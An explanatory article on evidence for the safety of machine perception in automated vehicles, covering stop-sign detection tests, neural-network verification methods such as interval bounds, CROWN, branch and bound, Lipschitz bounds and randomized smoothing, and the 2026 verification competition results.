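# Certified robustness and scenario-based testing as evidence that machine perception is safe

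## What has to be shown before machine perception can be called safe?

Machine perception is the part of an automated vehicle, aircraft or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Neural networks now do most of this work. Their behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often millions, that a training procedure fits to example data. Because no engineer writes the rules, it is hard to predict what a network will do in fog, in low sun or behind a dirty lens. Developers and researchers offer two main kinds of evidence about this behaviour. The first, a robustness certificate, is a mathematical proof that the network's output stays acceptable for every input in a defined set (it is not a regulator's approval). The second, scenario-based testing, runs the system under chosen conditions and records what happens.

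Consider a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, about 48 km/h, with a camera and a network that must recognise the sign early enough for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built this case at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using five object detectors and the driving simulator CARLA. Their stopping distance adds the metres covered while the system reacts to the metres covered while it brakes:

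stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. For a one-second reaction time on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the formula gives just under 26 metres, and the simulations use 25.55. Each detector gives every object it detects a confidence between 0 and 1. The detectors pass if their average confidence in the stop sign reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres away, and the average should stay at or above 0.75 after that.

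In clear air, with nothing in front of the sign, the detectors passed comfortably. Fog and the height of the sun had more effect than any other weather setting. The researchers also altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. With the altered sign and simulated glare straight ahead, average confidence was about 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.82 at 19.55 metres and fell back to 0.40 three metres later. The altered sign also gave about 0.40 at the stopping distance in clear weather, so glare doesn't fully explain the low confidence there. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs and are not any carmaker's product, and CARLA simplifies weather. The results are therefore more useful as an illustration of how to test safety than as a measurement of any car on the road.

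### What a perception network does

A perception network takes in data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or other sensors and outputs objects, classes, positions or, in some designs, a steering command. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the network turns camera images into a list of detected objects or a map that labels every pixel, and passes the result to the planning software. The planner does not receive the images, so if the network misses a stop sign, the planner cannot respond to it unless a stored map or another sensor supplies it.

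The list can be wrong in several ways. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) separates uncertainty about an object's state, existence and class. The network may place the stop sign ten metres too far away, miss it, or classify it as another sign.

With ordinary software, an engineer would write down the correct behaviour and check the program against it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines the perception task as a function T that gives the right output for every possible input. The network C is built to approximate T, and a misperception is any input x for which C(x) differs from T(x). But nobody has a full definition of T. Developers have only examples of it, in the form of a large number of images that people have labelled.

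The definition is hard to write in words. *Merriam-Webster* defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, leaves out people in wheelchairs. A pedestrian could instead be defined by legs, torso, arms and head, but each of those is as hard to define over an array of pixels as the pedestrian was. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats this regress as a problem of grounding. Even a stop sign is hard to define in pixels. Traffic law fixes the shape and colour of the metal plate, but it does not settle which pixel values count as red at dusk, or how much of the octagon a branch may hide before the right answer becomes "no readable sign".

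The White Paper therefore counts the dataset as part of the specification, so a gap in the data is a gap in the requirement. This fits badly with ISO 26262, the car industry's established standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, which implicitly assumes that developers can specify all functionality. Hoss and colleagues report the conclusion drawn in the literature that if perception cannot be fully specified, it cannot be fully verified either, and testing it is in general incomplete.

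*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) observes that robustness to input perturbations has a natural mathematical formulation, whereas the requirement to "detect all and only the elements that matter for control" has none. Robustness certificates are appealing largely because they address the part of the problem that can be stated mathematically, but anyone relying on them still has to argue how large that part is.

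### Why a good score on held-out images is not enough

Developers usually set aside some labelled images, train the network on the others, and report how often it is right on the images they set aside. This score is useful for comparing networks, but it is weak evidence of safety, largely because it is an average over those images.

A low average miss rate can hide poor performance in rare conditions. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system combining camera and lidar missed 0.49% of traffic signs over 221,068 test sequences. Only 1,629 of those sequences, fewer than one in a hundred, contained fog, and there the system missed 0.72%, which is a good result. If it had missed 10% of signs in fog, the overall figure would have risen only to about 0.56%, assuming foggy sequences hold about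 as many signs as the others. Labels can also get worse in the same conditions as the images. The system missed only 0.17% of signs at night, but the researchers warn that the people who checked the annotations also had more trouble making out distant signs in the dark, so the true figure may be higher.

Many datasets contain very few examples of difficult conditions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) examined 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and found glare in three and night or low light in two. *GLARE* (2022) reported that two widely used traffic-sign datasets contained no sun glare. Detectors that had done well on signs without glare had an average detection score of 19.4 out of 100 when tested on signs with glare. Training on glare images raised the average to 42.3, which is still not good.

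A plain score also gives every error the same weight. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard detection metrics penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as a missed vehicle 10 metres straight ahead. The paper estimates how much braking or steering each error would require, and finds that between 65% and 93% of errors on two driving datasets fall below its thresholds for criticality. So a network with a worse score may be safer if its errors are mostly harmless.

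Finally, a score over separate images does not account for their order. Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car at 10 miles per hour towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. Average confidence stayed high from about 28 metres to 12, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered at about 7. Most frames would count as successes, but a planner that had begun to brake for the sign might have stopped braking when the detection was lost.

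### Fog, attackers and things never seen before

A natural perturbation is a change in the sensor data caused by the environment or the sensor rather than by an attacker, such as fog, glare, blur, dirt or a misaligned camera. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker or an algorithm chooses in order to make the network fail, such as a patch on a stop sign printed with a texture computed to confuse detectors. Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial" more loosely, to include a parked ambulance or a tree that covers part of the sign. Under the stricter definition, the ambulance is a natural perturbation because nobody parked it there to make the network fail.

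Attackers and fog raise different questions about safety. An attacker will look for the worst possible change to the image, so that change has to be considered however improbable it is. Fog is not chosen to cause errors, so it matters how often it occurs, as well as how thick it gets and what it does to the image. It may change nearly every pixel by a very large amount.

Both kinds of perturbation degrade an image that the network could otherwise have handled. An object or place absent from the training data poses a different problem, because there is no familiar image to degrade. An example is a stop sign of a foreign design, seen on a clear day through a clean lens. Pavlitska and colleagues list lack of robustness and lack of generalisation as separate but connected limitations of neural networks. In practice, the two problems can overlap. The detectors in the *GLARE* experiments failed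 on a natural perturbation partly because their training data had never contained it.

### "For every" and "for these"

The claim behind a certificate can now be stated exactly. Let f be the network, x an input such as one photograph of the stop sign, and S(x) the perturbation set, meaning the set of altered versions of x that the claim covers. Let P be the requirement on the output, for example "stop sign has the highest score of all classes". Then f is locally robust at x if

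for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) satisfies P.

*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions by formal methods, uses essentially this formulation. S(x) is most often a norm ball, the set of all images whose pixel differences from x, measured by a chosen norm, stay within a radius ε. Under the maximum norm, no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. A program called a verifier tries to prove the statement for the whole set at once or to find a counterexample.

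A test supports a different statement. Someone runs the network on inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and finds that

f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ) all satisfied P.

A proof can cover every image in a set that is far too large to test. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numerical values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the usual scale of 256, there are 3 to the power 3,072 possible images, or about 10 to the power 1,465, and most people could not tell them from the original. A billion tests would leave practically all of them untried.

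On the other hand, a test can use real fog. The inputs x₁ to xₙ may come from any road in any weather, without a mathematical description of the weather. A certificate holds only inside S(x). If S(x) is a norm ball of tiny pixel changes, a foggy photograph of the same sign will normally lie far outside it, so the certificate won't cover it.

Local robustness also requires only that a network's answer be stable, whether or not it is correct. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines a network as locally robust in a ball if it gives all images in the ball the same class. A network that outputs "no sign" for every image meets this definition. The requirement P therefore has to name the right answer, which means a person must have labelled x. Stable errors also occur in practice. In a second run with the real car, at 25 miles per hour and again with a person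 partly in front of the sign, the five detectors of Vassilev and colleagues agreed almost completely that there was no stop sign, down to the stopping distance of about 19 metres.

### From one image to a safe vehicle

Engineers connect such results to driving partly through the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to operate. For the stop-sign network, the ODD might include paved roads up to 30 miles per hour in daylight and exclude dense fog. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) argues that measuring a system's overall robustness is generally impractical, but that assessment becomes feasible for specific, well-defined conditions. The ODD is the natural source of those conditions.

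A scenario is a described sequence of situations in which the system is run and judged. One example is the approach to the sign at 30 miles per hour with a given fog density, sun position and obstruction. Vassilev and colleagues produced 972 scenarios by combining three settings for each of five weather parameters with four levels of obstruction. According to the taxonomy that Hoss and colleagues adopt, a test needs a criterion, a metric and a reference in addition to a scenario. Here the metric is average confidence, the criterion is that it reaches 0.75 before 25.55 metres, and the reference is the simulator's record of where the sign stands.

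A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out its assumptions so that an outsider can audit them. Certificates and test results can serve as evidence under the rules of various standards, but neither is a safety case by itself.

Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on which of three claims it is meant to support. The narrowest is that the network is stable on one image, so that no change within S(x) makes it miss the stop sign in that photograph. A wider claim is that the perception function is good enough across its ODD, so that it finds stop signs early and reliably wherever the car may go. The third, which is the one the public cares about, is that the vehicle is safe.

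Moving from one image to the whole perception function already weakens the "for every" guarantee. Ideally, a designer would know that the network is stable around every possible input, which researchers call global robustness. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* notes that verifiers for this do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle. The common substitute is to check local robustness around each image in a test set and treat the outcome as an estimate for other inputs. This gives a proof around each of n images, but those images are still only a sample, and the designer faces the same question as a tester about whether the sample represents the ODD.

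Calling perception safe also requires defining what "good enough" means. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, work backwards from the risk of a crash to the detection range, timing and uncertainty that each driving situation can tolerate. In the stop sign example, the formula gives a stopping distance of 50.72 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, about double the dry figure. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry distance in all their simulations, including those with rain, to isolate the effect on perception. A network that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would therefore pass, even though the car might slide past the sign.

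Safety cases often lack an argument linking the performance of the perception function to the safety of the vehicle. Salay and colleagues take two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template: a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, and the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Nothing in the template connects the two numbers. They propose looking for hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left, one such pattern is a run of frames in which the network misses an oncoming vehicle. Engineers then bound the probability of each pattern, assuming that all other components work as designed, which needs its own evidence. A vehicle may also avoid a crash despite poor perception if the planner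 has time to correct for it.

The safety claim must also cover how the vehicle behaves once its perception has degraded. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded an investigation of Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis was that a later update to the function that detects degraded vision might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked the company for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).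 Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) listed detecting when a vehicle has left its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, among their open problems.

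## How does a robustness certificate work, and what exactly does it state?

Because the perturbation set is too large to test image by image, a verifier calculates a limit on the network's output. For the stop-sign photograph, the relevant output is the margin, the score for "stop sign" minus the score for some other class. If the smallest margin in the set is above zero for every other class, no image in the set changes the answer. The exact smallest margin is hard to find, but the verifier can show that it is positive by calculating a lower bound, a number that is provably no greater than the smallest margin, and checking that this bound is above zero. The same approach works for many other requirements, such as a maximum steering angle.

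Failing to find an image that fools a network does not prove that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a network on an image of a handwritten eight. They ran a standard attack, an algorithm that adjusts the image step by step to make the network fail, for 200 steps with ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. But an exhaustive search of the same set of allowed perturbations found an image that the network classified as a two.

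A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness is indispensable. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define completeness slightly differently, as accepting every true property, and point out that an ordinary attack can meet this definition. A program that runs the attack and answers "robust" whenever it fails will accept every robust network, but also some that are not robust. A sound but incomplete verifier can make the opposite error of failing to certify a robust network, in which case the developer loses a useful result but nobody is given false assurance.

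### Interval bound propagation

Most of the networks in this field use the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs are enough to show how the main methods differ. Let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1,

and let the requirement be that y is at least −0.1. Call the two terms A and B, so that y = A − B. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, y rises from 0 to 0.5, and after that it stays at 0.5. The requirement is therefore true, with room to spare. With one input anybody can see this from a graph, but an image has thousands of inputs and cannot be graphed in this way.

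Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one layer at a time. Where a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, the method works with the midpoint μ and half-width r of each interval:

new μ = W·μ + b

new r = |W|·r

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the interval.

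In the example, A lies between 0 and 1. The input to B lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the highest value of B from the lowest value of A gives −0.5, and subtracting the lowest value of B from the highest value of A gives 1. The method therefore returns the interval [−0.5, 1] for y, which does not prove that y is at least −0.1.

The interval is correct but too wide. Reaching −0.5 would require A = 0 and B = 0.5 at the same time, but A is 0 only at x = 0 and B is 0.5 only at x = 1. The method treats A and B as separate intervals, so it ignores that both depend on the same x. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer. The method is fast, however, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues used that speed to include the interval bound in training, and found that networks can adapt until the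 bound becomes fairly tight. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the bound is often too loose to be useful.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps more of the connection between neurons. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and then works with the lines. Let z be the input to a ReLU, and suppose that earlier steps have shown that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU simply returns z. If u is at most 0, it returns 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and CROWN uses

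a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l),

where a can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, A is never off, so A = x exactly. B is unstable, with z = x − 0.5, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, and its upper line works out as 0.5x. Therefore

y = A − B ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x,

which is never below 0 on this range. That proves the requirement in a single pass. CROWN succeeds where intervals failed because x stays in the formula until the end, so a high B can only occur together with a high A.

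In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes lines for ReLUs layer by layer until it reaches the input. The result is a linear lower bound, c·x + d. Over a norm ball with centre x₀ and radius ε, under the maximum norm, the lowest value of that expression is

c·x₀ + d − ε·(sum of the absolute values of the entries of c).

This takes no search, and the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues also give suitable lines for other common activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

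Lines can be too loose as well. Suppose x may now range from −1 to 1. The true minimum of y is still 0, because both ReLUs return 0 when x is negative. But A has become unstable, and CROWN has to choose a slope a for its lower line. The upper line for B is now 0.25(x + 1), which gives

y ≥ a·x − 0.25(x + 1).

Zhang and colleagues' rule sets a = 1 here and gives a lower bound of −1, which is worse than the −0.5 from plain intervals. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can only loosen it. The best slope in this example, 0.25, gives a bound of −0.25. That is still below the required −0.1, so the verifier cannot certify the property, even though it is true.

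Researchers have developed tighter relaxations that describe several neurons jointly. Semidefinite relaxations include the products of all pairs of neurons, which takes a lot of computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) includes only selected pairs and obtains bounds between the linear and semidefinite ones. These methods are sound but still incomplete.

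### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. In the original example, with x from 0 to 1, it is enough to split x at 0.5 and use plain intervals:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, A lies between 0 and 0.5 and B is 0, so y is at least 0.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, A lies between 0.5 and 1 and B between 0 and 0.5, so y is again at least 0.

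The two parts cover the whole range, so the lower bound for the whole is 0 and the requirement holds.

Splitting also works for the wider range from −1 to 1. If x is negative, both neurons are off and y is exactly 0. If x is 0 or more, CROWN's bound of 0.5x applies again.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the general procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier repeatedly picks a region, splits it, and calculates a lower bound on the smallest output for each part. It also looks for an actual input with a low output, since any such input puts an upper limit on the smallest output. It discards any part whose lower bound meets the requirement. It stops when no parts are left, which proves that the requirement holds, or when it finds an input that breaks the requirement, which is a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural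 Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verification methods are special cases of this procedure.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that interval bound propagation and CROWN are incomplete on their own, but that branching can make them complete. Splitting the input is usually impractical for images because they have too many pixel values. Verifiers such as that of Xu and colleagues instead split on the neurons, with one branch where a ReLU is on and another where it is off. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can compute an exact answer. But n unstable neurons have 2 to the power n combinations of states, which for 100 neurons is about 10 to the power 30. Good bounds can let the verifier discard most combinations without examining them, but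 this isn't guaranteed. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The condition "given enough time" in the definition of completeness is therefore important.

Xu and colleagues also found that branching alone does not guarantee completeness, because some combinations of states are impossible. In the example, the branch where A is off and B is on would need an x that is both below 0 and at least 0.5. A bounding method that ignores these conditions computes y = 0.5 − x over the full range from −1 to 1 and gets a lower bound of −0.5. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot settle the branch, even though the branch contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues solve this by running a linear program, which is a slower but exact check, only where it is needed to detect such contradictions. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) includes the on and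 off conditions in the bound propagation itself, which gives tighter bounds on each branch without a linear program. If the user stops this verifier early, the bounds it has reached remain valid, so it is still sound but no longer complete.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The methods above take a finished network and analyse it around one input. Another approach is to design the network so that its output cannot change quickly anywhere. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* how this yields a certificate. When distances are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared differences), the certified radius is

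radius = margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls while its rival rises. If the top two scores are 2 apart and L is 1, the radius is about 1.41. If L is 10, the same margin gives only 0.14.

A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

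The simplest way to obtain L is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. The constant of a ReLU is 1, and that of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector. The product is always a valid upper limit, but it is usually far too high. In the two-neuron example, each of the two weight matrices has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, but the true constant is 1 because y never changes faster than x. At x = 0.5, y is also 0.5 and can fall by 0.6 before it breaks the requirement. With L = 2, this certifies only the inputs within 0.3 of that point, from x = 0.2 to x = 0.8, while the true constant would certify the whole range from 0 to 1.

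For this reason designers usually build the limit in from the start. During training, they can penalise matrices that stretch their inputs too much, compute each matrix by a formula that keeps its constant at or below 1, or use an algorithm that keeps the matrices within the permitted set. Training also has to increase the margins, because a network with tiny margins would have tiny certificates even if its constant were low. Increasing the margins usually reduces ordinary accuracy. The standard attention layer, on which transformer networks depend, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

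Any error in L must be on the high side. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that power iteration, a common way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector, does not guarantee this. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Their certifier uses a slower method that always gives an upper bound. It also calculates a separate constant for each pair of classes, which is more precise than one constant for the whole output.

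Once L is known, computing a certificate takes no more computation than one ordinary run of the network. A car could in principle compute one for every camera image as it drives, whereas branch and bound is far too slow for this.

### Randomized smoothing

Very large networks are difficult to bound by any of these methods. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, is added to every pixel value. To estimate this class, the method runs f on many noisy copies of x and takes the most common result.

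A small change to x shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose f chooses "stop sign" for a noisy copy with probability at least p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible f with this property divides its classes along a flat boundary. That boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If the image moves all the way to the boundary, half the copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. The certified radius is therefore

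R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If the image moves half that distance, "stop sign" still gets at least about 88% of the vote. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, it uses 100 noisy copies to select the likely winning class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on p, which goes into the formula. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 would give a bound of 0.99. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains. The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes are for the same class, the bound on p stays slightly below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

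Unlike the others, the resulting certificate holds only with a stated confidence, which was 99.9% in these experiments. Each time the program certifies an image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a radius within which g is not robust. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. Taking more samples can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

The certificate also applies only to g, not to the original network f, which may still misclassify an image well inside the radius. A car therefore benefits only if it runs the whole vote. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies of the image. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels two metres. However, g abstained on 12% of the images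 with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000.

### How to read a certificate

A complete certificate for the stop-sign network might read as follows, with each part limiting the claim: for this set of weights, and for every image whose pixel values differ by at most 1/255 from those of this photograph, the class "stop sign" has the highest score in exact arithmetic.

The proof applies to **one network** with particular numerical weights. If the developer retrains or compresses the network, it becomes a different function and needs a new proof. The noise level is also part of what defines a smoothed classifier.

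A certificate from CROWN or branch and bound applies to only one input image. A Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, but the certified radius still depends on the margin at each image and may be close to zero for another image.

**The perturbation set.** A radius is meaningless without its norm and the scale of the pixel values. The smoothing radius of 1.16 is a Euclidean distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so it covers changing one pixel value from black to white. It does not cover raising every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255, because those changes add up to a distance of about 1.52. Some researchers base the set on weather or camera geometry instead of a norm ball.

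The output property must specify the correct class, and it covers where a detector places the sign only if it also specifies the position.

Most proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, a standard number format, Szász and colleagues show that 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies between machines or even between runs. A proof about the real-number network therefore does not automatically hold for the deployed one, and Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that exploit this difference. Rounding can also invalidate smoothing certificates. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier that receives wrong certificates for this reason, and proposes a corrected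 procedure. Rounding affects counterexamples too, because an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it in different implementations. The competition organisers therefore settled on one fixed software version for checking counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Researchers usually summarise many certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies for a stated perturbation set. A certified accuracy is uninformative without its perturbation set, because it depends on how large the allowed perturbations are. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, for a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. At a radius of 2, the best figure was 19%.

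### What "not certified" means

An image can lack a certificate for several reasons, but only one shows a fault in the network: the verifier has found a counterexample, which is an image inside the set that breaks the requirement. In the worked example, x = 0 would be a counterexample if the requirement were that y is at least 0.1.

The bound may instead be too loose, as it was on the range from −1 to 1, where linear relaxation could only show that y is at least −0.25 although y never falls below 0. The verifier may also run out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes for each image and then tried a relaxation that needs less computation. If both failed, they counted the image as open to attack, so their published error rates may be too high. With smoothing, an image may go uncertified because the vote was too close.

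Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested a network that reads handwritten digits. With a slow semidefinite verifier alone, certified accuracy was 22%, partly because the solver failed to finish on some images. When they ran a faster linear verifier first and used the semidefinite one only on images the first did not certify, certified accuracy for the same network rose to 36%, and the total time fell from 156 minutes to 72. They put the upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy at 48%. The status of the 12% of images between those two figures is unknown, so it would be misleading to report them as either failures or safe.

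A prediction can be wrong and still have a valid certificate. Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions by checking them against the labels in a test set, but there are no labels on the road. A network with a known Lipschitz constant could produce a certificate for every frame. If it misclassified a half-hidden stop sign as part of a hedge by a wide margin, that frame would have a large certified radius.

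## How large a network and how large a perturbation can be certified today?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, provides the most current evidence of what verifiers can handle. Ladner and colleagues report the results for July 2026. Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Instances are grouped into sets called benchmarks. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and the tool with the highest total wins. All thirteen tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. The winner's machine had one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

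The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound. It resolved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

This share is weak evidence about the networks in a car. Almost a third of the instances, 1,080, come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input values. The people who proposed the benchmarks also selected many instances for difficulty. For one set of small photographs, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. Another benchmark includes instances that alpha-beta-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and yet another contains networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing the same function. Such choices can push the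 share up or down. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks.

Of the 209 instances that alpha-beta-CROWN did not resolve, 205 came from seven image benchmarks. It resolved 79% of the instances in those benchmarks.

### What the tools solved on images

The table gives the winner's results on the main vision benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues list them.

| Benchmark | Network | Image size in pixels | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
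|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | reduced YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | 32 × 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 32 × 32 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 64 × 64 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

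The object detector is the closest of these to what a car needs. It is a version of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, with the main part of the network replaced by a much smaller one. A full-HD camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels as the detector's input. The requirement is also modest. At least one box must still report the same object with enough confidence, but extra, false detections are allowed.

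The two vision transformers have two and three layers, and they classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255. Even so, the winning tool could not resolve 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

A different tool, ACT, got credit for proving all 200 in about a second each. The scoring cannot confirm this result, which would be a remarkable advance. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. They warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35 instances, while the winner proved 127. The safer figure for the transformers is therefore 123.

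VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 instances. This is less surprising given that some of the perturbation sets let only a single pixel change, though others let all 150,528 input values change. When few values can change, most neurons stay on or stay off, so the verifier has little to approximate. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows the perturbation set. The published descriptions of the VGG16 and YOLO benchmarks give no radius, so their results cannot serve as a general measure of robustness.

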